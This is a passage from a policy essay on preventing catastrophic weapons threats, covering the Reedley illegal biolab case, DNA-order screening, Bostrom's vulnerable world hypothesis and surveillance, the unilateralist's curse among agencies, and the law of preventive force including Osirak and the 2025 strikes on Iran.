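The case was still ongoing in late 2026. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial and that the judge moved sentencing to 14 December. On 9 November, nearly four years after Harper saw the hose, state health officials began removing the last material from the building, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). Earlier that year, investigators had found more vials and unknown liquids in a Las Vegas house they believed Zhu owned.

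Congress has moved slowly too. Jim Costa, the town's congressman, introduced a bill in October 2025. The following February, Ripon Advance's *Kiley seeks action on stalled bill to end illegal bio labs* described it as stuck in committee, and *Central Valley Congressman Costa Calls on Congress to Advance Bipartisan Illegal Biolab* (2026), from Costa's office, announced a request for an immediate hearing. In March two senators introduced the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, which would make distributors of highly dangerous germs keep logbooks. That bill also went to committee.

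The logbook is very close to Mill's register of poisons. It suits a case like Reedley, where a company with no laboratory licence was buying germs from ordinary suppliers. Someone reading the records could have noticed this and sent an inspector, without waiting for someone to notice a stray hose.

### Conditions on research money and DNA orders

Much of American policy on dangerous research works through conditions on funding, which are gentler than a ban because a scientist who dislikes them can turn down the money. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, experiments that could make a germ more harmful. It required agencies to end federal funding for this work in countries such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy replaced the rules from 2024. Institutions that broke the rules could lose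 federal research grants for up to five years.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but none had been issued when the deadline passed in September 2025. A pause is easy to reverse only if someone decides when it ends. Researchers whose work has stopped need to know which changes would let them resume; otherwise, the pause can become a ban that nobody has had to justify. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, since grant conditions don't apply to companies that receive no grants, like the one in Reedley.

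Screening DNA orders is milder still. Companies that make DNA for researchers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Honest customers lose little more than some time and privacy. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government grants to buy only from companies that screen. The May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise the framework and make it enforceable, and they missed that deadline too. At the time, no American law required every company to screen.

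Screening orders is a good case for a compulsory rule. A company that screens carefully has to pay for staff and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. If every company has to screen, the careful ones are no longer at a disadvantage. The rule also applies without evidence against any particular customer, and it stops a dangerous order before anyone has to consider a raid.

### When protection makes coercion unnecessary

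Governments can also reduce the harm an epidemic would do. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks protect people whether the germ comes from a weapon, a leak or nature. These measures don't require identifying a suspect, so they help even against laboratories that nobody has found. They also give officials little power to misuse, as long as people can refuse the vaccine. Cambridge's free vaccinations became coercive only when the city fined people who refused.

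Protection raises the action threshold because it leaves less loss for coercion to avert. Suppose protection would reduce the expected deaths from a real weapons project from 1,000 to 100. At a 67% chance of guilt, the raid would then save only about 6.7 more lives than the inspection, while its extra harm would still be equivalent to 9.4 deaths. The police should therefore inspect, even on evidence that would have justified a raid without the protection. Inspection is still worthwhile at a 4.3% chance of guilt, and would remain so until protection had reduced the expected deaths to about 17.

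Protection therefore replaces the harshest measures first, but it can't replace them all when the danger is very large. If a weapon would have killed a million people and protection saves 90% of them, 100,000 would still die, and the raid would easily be worthwhile at 4.3%.

Each kind of protection also has limits. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast but too late for many people. Filters and ventilation work without anyone identifying the germ, but only against germs that spread through indoor air. Detection systems can find an outbreak only after people have caught the disease. But they can reduce the coercion needed later, because a city that detects an outbreak at ten cases needs to quarantine far fewer people than one that detects it at ten thousand.

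Protection against mirror bacteria might fail. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and that the bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

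The appeal had no legal force. Voluntary restraint has a reasonable chance of succeeding while few laboratories could do the research and none depends on it for income, but a government could not rely on restraint once the research became easy. The scientists also exempted research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. A ban on all mirror chemistry would block those drugs, and it would fail the necessity step if a ban on building whole mirror bacteria protected people equally well.

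## Case-by-case judgement, fixed rules or permanent surveillance

So far the police have judged the laboratory case by case, on the evidence about that laboratory. A government could instead write fixed rules in advance, for instance that inspectors visit every company that buys certain germs without a licence. It could also watch everyone all the time and step in when someone starts preparing an attack. Permanent surveillance is by far the most drastic option, and the best-known reason for considering it is the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Bostrom set out in the 2019 paper of that name.

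### An urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

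Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most want ordinary things such as money and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

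He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. They can do only limited harm while mass destruction requires a government's resources. But if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, hundreds of them might each destroy a city. An online essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is probably true, but it matters much less if one person could release a germ that would kill billions than if devastating civilisation would take hundreds of separate attacks.

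For a similar reason, Bostrom doubts that changing would-be attackers' minds would achieve much. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user or 10,000 to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of willing users prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. Bostrom suggests that this would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. The same figures result if the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of several tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of one range, which is 10% of three ranges or 5% of six.

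Some black balls would lead governments or whole populations, rather than a few individuals, to cause a catastrophe. A new technology might let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, which would tempt both sides to attack first. Another might reward billions of people for small acts that together ruin the climate. Ordinary police can do little about a government that is planning a first strike. Bostrom therefore thinks that surviving black balls in general would require both policing that intercepts nearly every attempt at mass destruction and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Sometimes a single threat would require both, because someone could release a deadly germ in a country that refused to monitor its citizens.

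Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a 2026 interview with Gulan Media (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*), he said AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from making civilisation this vulnerable.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take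 less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

Even a very accurate system of this size would make many mistakes. If it flagged one in every 10,000 innocent people each day, that would be 800,000 people in a world of eight billion. An officer could clear most of them within minutes, but if one flag in 1,000 led to an armed visit, armed police would still visit 800 innocent people a day, or 292,000 a year.

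Bostrom himself describes other dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. People who knew that everything was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show a better way. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, and letting each official see only what the task requires. He doesn't claim to know how well this would work.

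He also limits the argument to supporting the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It gives no reason to police unpopular opinions. But the same cameras would record both, so the limit would depend entirely on the people and rules controlling the cameras.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends the Panopticon. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against such powers. He also states, in a list of policy implications at the start, that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. Futurism's *Big Brother* described the Panopticon as Bostrom's proposal, but also quoted his remark at a TED conference that mass surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks".

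Researchers who study extreme risks have had the same argument. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn of the dangers of exceptional actions meant to prevent catastrophe. They presented Bostrom's paper as a case for extreme surveillance, and his defenders replied that the two had overlooked his qualifications. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković also writes that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, because his measures become more severe only as the threat does.

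The defenders are right that the text does not recommend building the Panopticon now. But the critics' worry about its effects is reasonable, because an official who reads only the policy summary could easily remember the surveillance and forget that the case for it depends on an unproven hypothesis.

### Replies to the hypothesis

Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger government because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects to this in his similarly titled reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson argues that if Bostrom is looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government, someone should also look for unfamiliar dangers. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has seen no data series that shows it. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong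 one. This is good evidence against a steady increase in the danger, but weaker evidence against the sudden increase that a black ball would bring.

More generally, Hanson worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit one extreme case, and policies designed around extreme scenarios may go wrong in the same way. Officials would have to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that calls for less, with little evidence about either.

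Other critics think inventors can find antidotes. If an urn holds one black ball and one white ball that makes the black one harmless, people who draw one ball at a time have a 50% chance of drawing the black one first, but people who draw both at once are safe. On this view, broad and rapid research can reduce the danger, and a government that slows research to avoid black balls may also delay vaccines and protective equipment. The argument works only if every black ball has an antidote and people get it in time. Many people did not get COVID-19 vaccines in time.

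These critics also expect a world government to be dangerous in itself. States have carried out many of the deadliest conquests and massacres in history. A government with the Panopticon would want to stay in power, and it could use the cameras to find its opponents. It might also keep the most dangerous weapons, and Bostrom mentions that a global authority could hold a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to build one secretly. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not want to solve it. Many states, for example, fail to deal with pollution that they could easily tax.

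Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's analysis but proposes two steps that stop short of surveillance. Researchers could first map possible technologies and how each depends on others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Governments could then use the map to roughly locate the black balls and steer research away from them. This would be more useful than waiting for a dangerous invention and then policing everyone who might use it. However, a good map would also help anyone who wanted a black ball, so researchers would have to keep parts of it secret.

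Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want mass destruction. He suspects that totalitarian rule creates many of them, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If the effect is real, surveillance could create such people faster than it catches them. The novel is not evidence for the effect, and Ćirković asks for more research. Bostrom's calculation also suggests that having fewer such people would reduce the risk only slightly. Ćirković replies that even a slight reduction would give us more time, and that many attacks probably need several people to work together.

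The world may still face black balls, but the Panopticon would endanger people everywhere from the start, while its main benefit depends on an invention that may never appear. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of key materials, though he warns that they would protect against only some threats and perhaps only for a time. Governments can introduce these measures through fixed rules or case by case.

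### Judging each threat on its evidence

Case-by-case assessment lets officials respond to what a particular person has done. They can choose a measure that fits the evidence, and that person can answer the evidence instead of being treated as a member of a suspicious category. Officials can also use facts that no lawmaker foresaw, such as a garden hose sticking out of an empty warehouse. A mistake about one laboratory need not affect the next, whereas officials who follow a bad rule repeat its mistake every time.

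Careful assessment is slow. At 50 hours per laboratory, assessing all 100,000 flagged laboratories would take five million hours, or a year's work for about 2,800 people. Governments that have to agree with each other take longer still. Bostrom points out that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Motivated reasoning is another weakness. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes how scientists answered criticism of research that could make flu viruses more dangerous. They defended their own field and relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Police officers who have raised an alarm have the opposite incentive. Neither group should have the final say, even if they are sincere.

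Judgements also vary between assessors. Extreme disasters are so rare that there is little data on them. Armstrong notes that people therefore depend on their models and reach very different conclusions. Two police forces could read the same file and disagree about whether the risk meets the threshold for a raid, so whether the owner is held overnight would depend on which force received the file.

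### Rules and standards

Legal theorists discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers set the detailed content of a rule when they issue it, while a court sets the detailed content of a standard later, when it decides whether someone's conduct met it. "Do not keep these germs without a licence" is a rule, and "handle dangerous germs with reasonable care" is a standard.

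In an earlier article, Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. A rule is usually more expensive to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. A standard is usually more expensive to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it means, and so does the judge. If writing a rule costs *F*, applying it costs *r* each time, and applying a standard costs *s* each time, then over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

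*n* > *F* / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose that experts need 2,000 hours to write a rule about storing germs. Applying the rule takes one hour per case, while deciding whether a laboratory took reasonable care takes 50. The rule saves time overall if it covers at least 41 cases. Rules therefore suit checks on freezers and purchases, since there may be thousands to do every year. Credible reports of a secret weapons project are rare and differ from each other, so officials would spend a lot of time writing a detailed rule that they would seldom use.

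The need to prevent harm is another reason to prefer rules for everyday safety. If a court defines "reasonable care" only after a leak, its ruling comes too late for anyone the leak killed. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out in advance what the law requires. An honest scientist can check a licence condition before ordering anything. Rules also make it harder for officials to invent a reason to close a critic's laboratory while leaving an identical one open.

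The main drawback of rules is that they can cover too much or too little. Suppose the police had to raid every laboratory with hidden rooms. On the earlier figures, they would raid 2,088 laboratories, 1,998 of them innocent, and miss the ten weapons projects without hidden rooms. A narrower rule might cover only laboratories that had also placed an order under a false name. It would spare many innocent laboratories but miss more weapons projects, and a careful owner who read the rule would order under his real name. The rule that left the Reedley vials untested also covered too little.

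New technologies make this worse, because lawmakers seldom regulate them in advance and, as Armstrong says, seldom do it well when they try. A simple rule can also treat very different cases alike. Cheney's "one percent doctrine", for example, treated very different probabilities as if they were the same.

### When several agencies can act alone

A country may also have several agencies that can each act against the laboratory, such as the local police, the health department and the intelligence service. Suppose there are ten, and each wrongly sees a threat in a harmless laboratory 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore about 40%. For *N* agencies that each make this mistake with probability *p*, the chance is

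1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20 agencies it rises to 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises even if every agency is honest and unbiased, because the most alarmed agency decides for all of them. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, and it took only one who thought it harmless to introduce one of the country's worst pests.

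The curse also works in reverse. If any agency can block action, the least alarmed one decides, and the group fails to act on real threats. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto most of its resolutions. The table shows how the two kinds of error change with the number of agencies that must agree. It assumes that each agency recognises a real weapons project 70% of the time, again independently of the others.

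| Agencies that must see a threat | Chance of acting against a harmless laboratory | Chance of missing a real weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 40% | Under 0.001% |
| At least 2 | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| At least 3 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| At least 6 | Under 0.001% | 15% |
| All 10 | Almost zero | 97% |

Requiring three of the ten agencies to agree removes nearly all the false alarms while missing very few weapons. Requiring a simple majority would be too cautious here, because each agency misses a real weapon much more often than it reports one that doesn't exist. But these results hold only if the agencies' judgements are independent. If all ten rely on one informant like Curveball, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a false alarm stays at 5% however many must agree.

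An agency can also correct for the curse without a vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the problem assumes each agency acts only on its own impression. A more thoughtful agency would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else has acted, which suggests that the others saw no threat. With the figures in the table, one alarm multiplies the odds of a weapon by 14, and each agency that looked and saw nothing divides them by about 3.2, so three such agencies are enough to outweigh the alarm.

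This reasoning becomes circular if everyone uses it, because the silence of an agency that would have stayed silent anyway gives the others no information. The mathematical solution is for each alarmed agency to act only some of the time. The essay's example has 15 decision-makers, each right 75% of the time. Before anyone weighs the evidence, acting is as likely to be good as bad, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Each decision-maker who favours acting should do so with a probability of about 15%. When acting is a bad idea, this lowers the chance that somebody does it from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote lowers it to under 2% without leaving the decision to chance.

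Bostrom and colleagues likewise recommend sharing evidence, following laws that assign the decision to someone, or voting. They admit that much progress came from people who defied the majority, which gives some reason to doubt this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial.

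That is a poor argument for letting any agency use force, even if it may be true of inventors and whistleblowers. A whistleblower gives other people information and lets them decide what to do with it, while an agency that raids a building has already decided. The laboratory's former employee should be free to go to the police without anyone's agreement, but the police should need more than their own certainty that they are right before they lock up the owner.

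### Fixed triggers and limits, with judgement between them

These arguments favour combining rules with judgement. Fixed triggers would open an inquiry, so officials could not ignore a warning because they were busy or the owner had powerful friends. A trigger might be an unlicensed purchase of a listed germ, a refusal to admit inspectors, or a first-hand report of hidden rooms. Triggers can be fairly sensitive because they lead only to a records check or an inspection. With hidden rooms as the trigger, officials would examine 2,088 laboratories instead of assessing all 100,000 in detail.

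Fixed prohibitions would limit what officials could do during the inquiry, whatever they thought they had found. The law could ban torture and indefinite detention outright. It could also bar officials from detaining anyone on one informant's unverified word, and from destroying samples before testing them unless keeping the samples would be dangerous. Lawmakers should set these limits in advance, while people are calm.

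Officials would judge each case within the limits set by the triggers and prohibitions. They would estimate the probability of a weapon, compare the available measures, and record their reasons. Since two agencies can read the same file differently, more agencies should have to agree to more severe measures. Any one agency could order an inspection. For a harmless laboratory, the 40% chance of a false alarm would then mean an expected harm equivalent to losing about 0.24 lives. If any one agency could order a raid, the expected harm would be equivalent to losing four lives, compared with about 0.12 if three agencies had to agree.

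This arrangement keeps some of the faults of each part. Owners can learn the triggers and avoid them, and officials can still reason badly once an inquiry is open. In the example, ten weapons projects have no hidden rooms and would never set off the trigger. On the earlier figures, inspecting every laboratory like them would do more harm than good, but officials could inspect a small random sample each year. The sample would probably miss all ten, but officials would still learn from it if weapons projects were far more common than they had assumed. Owners who had avoided every trigger also couldn't rule out an inspection.

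## Military force against another country's weapons programme

The police can search the laboratory because it is in their own country. If a foreign government owned it, no judge could give them a warrant, and they could inspect it only with that government's consent. If that government refused, stopping the work by force would mean sabotage, a raid or bombing. Such an attack can kill many more innocent people than a mistaken arrest, and it can start a war.

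### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. It also has the burden of showing that its action was self-defence, as D'Alessandra (2026) notes in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*.

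Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force. *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025) quotes the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell, who thinks striking first is always unlawful unless the UN Security Council has authorised it. The United States and many other countries accept a right of anticipatory self-defence, meaning pre-emptive force against an imminent attack.

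The usual standard for striking first in self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that a state may strike first only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that "no choice of means" means a government must first exhaust peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy. The force must also be proportionate.

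Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example of a lawful first strike, on the grounds that Egypt was about to launch a large attack. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. A weapons programme seldom comes close to meeting this standard, because a half-built reactor poses no immediate threat. Most lawyers read the law as allowing a preventive attack on a weapons programme only with the Security Council's authorisation.

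### Whether imminence is the right test

The case against the *Caroline* standard is that it was written for ships and armies that people could see coming. A government can build a nuclear weapon in secret and launch it in minutes. If its enemies must wait until an attack is imminent, they may get no chance to stop it. The State Department's legal adviser made this argument in an April 2026 memorandum, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), writing that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack by a hostile regime would come before the regime had the weapon.

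Waiting can also make a threat harder to stop. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane point out in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then averting the threat would require greater sacrifices. The police faced the same trade-off when they considered waiting a week for a reliable test.

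Some lawyers would therefore replace imminence with the "last window of opportunity". On this view, a state may act if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, finds support for this in a 2016 report by the Obama administration. The report's factors for deciding whether a threat is imminent included the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and the chance of a better opportunity to stop it.

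The window for action can close because the target is getting stronger, whether or not it plans to attack anyone. In March 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that within about 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. Almost any government with a rearming rival could make a similar claim. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) cites the philosopher David Luban, who objects that a general rule allowing attacks on distant threats would permit too many wars.

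The rule would also apply to both sides. Israel has confirmed that it spent months planning the 2026 attack with the United States. If a closing window were enough to justify an attack, Iran could have claimed the right to strike first during those months. Each side would then have a reason to attack before the other did. In practice, strong states would benefit most, because a weak state that struck first would usually lose.

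Timing is probably not what matters most morally, since an attack planned for next year can be as certain as one planned for tomorrow. But requiring a threat to be imminent has a practical advantage. Other governments can often see troops gathering at a border, while they usually have to take a claim about a secret programme on trust. The false reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories gave them good reason to doubt such claims. Anyone who wants to relax the imminence test therefore needs another way to stop governments from judging their own cases.

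### The High-level Panel's five criteria

In 2003 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, appointed a High-level Panel to consider threats to international security. Its 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, recommended leaving Article 51 as it was. The Panel accepted that a state could act alone against an imminent attack, but said it should take its evidence of a more distant threat to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, there would still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the state could ask again later. The Panel thought that allowing one state to act preventively on its own judgement would mean allowing every state to do so.

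The Panel proposed five criteria for the Council to consider before authorising force:

1. **Seriousness of threat.** The threatened harm is clear and serious enough to justify force.
2. **Proper purpose.** The main purpose is to stop that threat, whatever other motives the attackers have.
3. **Last resort.** There are reasonable grounds for believing that nothing short of force would succeed.
4. **Proportional means.** The scale, duration and intensity of the attack are the minimum needed.
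5. **Balance of consequences.** The attack has a reasonable chance of success, and its consequences are unlikely to be worse than those of inaction.

These criteria are close to the proportionality test that judges apply to domestic measures, but the Security Council never adopted them and no court applies them to its decisions. A permanent member can also veto a justified action for selfish reasons. The criteria would still help a government decide whether to ask for authorisation, and other states decide whether to support the request.

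### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

Buchanan and Keohane think the present system is both too strict and too lax. A single veto in the UN Security Council can block a justified attack, but nobody has to answer for it if the Council approves an unjustified one. They propose making governments on both sides of the argument accountable.

A state that wants to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge afterwards whether its claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state would face penalties, such as paying compensation or losing much of its say over a country it had occupied. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could place assets in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage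 crisis in 1981.

States that opposed the action would be accountable too. If the review showed that the threat was real and the attackers had acted proportionately, the opponents might have to help pay for reconstruction or peacekeeping. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, which can't be vetoed, so that the attackers couldn't block it. If the Council blocked a proposed attack, its supporters could take their case to a coalition of democratic states with its own system of review.

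A simple calculation shows why penalties might help. Suppose a government values stopping a real weapons programme at 100, and a war would cost it 20 whether or not the programme exists. It gains from attacking whenever it thinks the programme is more than 20% likely to be real. If it must also pay 80 when there is no programme, it gains only if

100*p* > 20 + 80(1 − *p*)

The probability must now exceed about 56%. The penalty makes the government take account of some of the harm a false alarm does to others. It works only if the government expects to pay, and a leader who will have left office before the review may not care.

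The political scientist Michael Doyle has proposed standards for deciding when a threat justifies preventive war. Banta describes them as the harm expected, its likelihood, the legitimacy of the response, and the legality of each side's conduct. Doyle multiplies these factors, so a high score on one can compensate for a low score on another. A government could then make up for poor evidence by describing a larger disaster, as in the laboratory case.

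### Objections to the proposal

In *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argues that anyone who defends preventive force must explain how a state can be liable to attack for aggression that others only expect from it. He argues that Buchanan and Keohane have not done so. McMahan left a similar question open about individuals who are preparing to kill.

Buchanan answers that a state can already be doing wrong by imposing a dire risk on others. This seems right about leaders who are secretly building a weapon they intend to use, but it is much less convincing about conscripts and civilians, who may know nothing about the weapon. Harming them in an attack on the programme would have to be justified as the lesser evil, and the attackers would owe them compensation even if they were right about the weapon.

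Other critics doubt that the institutions would work. Banta reports Richard Tuck's argument that the reviewers could not bind powerful states without something close to a world government. Buchanan replies that powerful states would accept the system because they need allies and credibility. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Security Council had not approved, gives this some support. Other countries had paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost in Iraq. The United States still invaded, so the incentive was not strong enough to stop it. Peter Sutch also objects that a coalition of democracies would have special rights over everyone else, which conflicts with the legal equality of states.

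Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, doubts that a government could keep a preventive war small. Koh argues that people who think someone is about to hit them, and perhaps kill them, have no reason to hold back. Buchanan replies that the prospect of a review would change the attackers' incentives. It might, but commanders who fear for their soldiers' lives may care more about winning quickly than about a hearing years later.

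Banta's own objection is that Buchanan and Doyle say too little about what happens after the war. A distant threat often comes from a government's intentions, so removing the threat may require replacing the government. People in the defeated country have no reason to trust an army that attacked them for something their leaders had not yet done, and their resentment can lead to years of violence. Banta tests this by imagining the 2003 Iraq war with the proposed institutions in place, and concludes that they would not have reduced the post-war harm enough to make the war proportionate.

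A government should therefore count the harm of a long aftermath before it attacks, even if it plans a short war. This does not rule out every preventive attack, since a raid on one building need not lead to an occupation.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Finucane recalls that the United States found no evidence of a planned Iraqi attack and held that a state's military capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify using force against it.

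The raid is easier to justify under the Panel's criteria than under the *Caroline* standard. It was brief and aimed at one site, and Israel struck before the reactor contained radioactive material that could have spread over Baghdad. Israel had also pressed France for years to cancel the project. But French technicians and international inspectors had access to the reactor, and Israel had not shown that tighter inspection would fail.

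People still disagree about whether the raid's consequences were good. It ended Iraq's most obvious route to a bomb. Dick Cheney, who was US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. If Iraq had owned a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, other countries might not have dared to drive it out.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route, and the programme was badly run. Even so, within a decade Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. By one estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. The programme ended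 only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, after which UN inspectors found and dismantled what was left.

These findings are consistent if the attack delayed the bomb Iraq might have built with the reactor but made its leaders more determined to build one another way. Nobody can know which effect was larger, because nobody knows what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor full of foreign staff. The case is therefore weak evidence that bombing works and a specific reason to fear that bombing can backfire.

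In the threshold calculation, *e* is the share of the expected loss that a measure averts, and it is negative when the measure backfires. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of building a bomb within ten years, and an attack on its reactor prompts a secret programme that raises the chance to 30%. The attack increases the expected loss by half, so *e* is −0.5. No probability that the threat is real can then justify the attack, and the more harm a bomb would do, the stronger the case for leaving the reactor alone.

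### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military bases and senior officials on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign, bombing the most heavily protected nuclear sites. According to Mekay, the two countries' main justification was that Iran was in the final stages of assembling a nuclear device, so this was the last chance to stop it. Israel did not publish most of the intelligence behind this claim.

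Iran had given other countries reason to worry. It had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, far beyond what it needed for electricity. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. But American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, also said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. In the terms used by the British inquiry into Iraq, Iran clearly had much of the capability for a weapon, but the evidence of a current weapons programme was weak.

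A group of UN human rights experts called the attacks a "blatant act of aggression" and saw no evidence that Iran was about to use a nuclear weapon. Some lawyers defended the strikes by arguing that Israel and Iran were already in conflict. European governments were torn between upholding the law and welcoming the result. President Macron of France acknowledged that the American strikes had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear facilities.

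According to early counts, at least 224 people died in Iran, mostly civilians, and 24 died in Israel. Iran's government later put its own toll at more than 1,000. The dead included nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel killed at home. D'Alessandra told Mekay that a scientist could be a lawful target only if his work was essential to producing a weapon that Iran was actively pursuing. Because it is uncertain whether Iran had a weapons programme, it is also uncertain whether Israel could lawfully kill the scientists.

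### The changing case for the 2026 war

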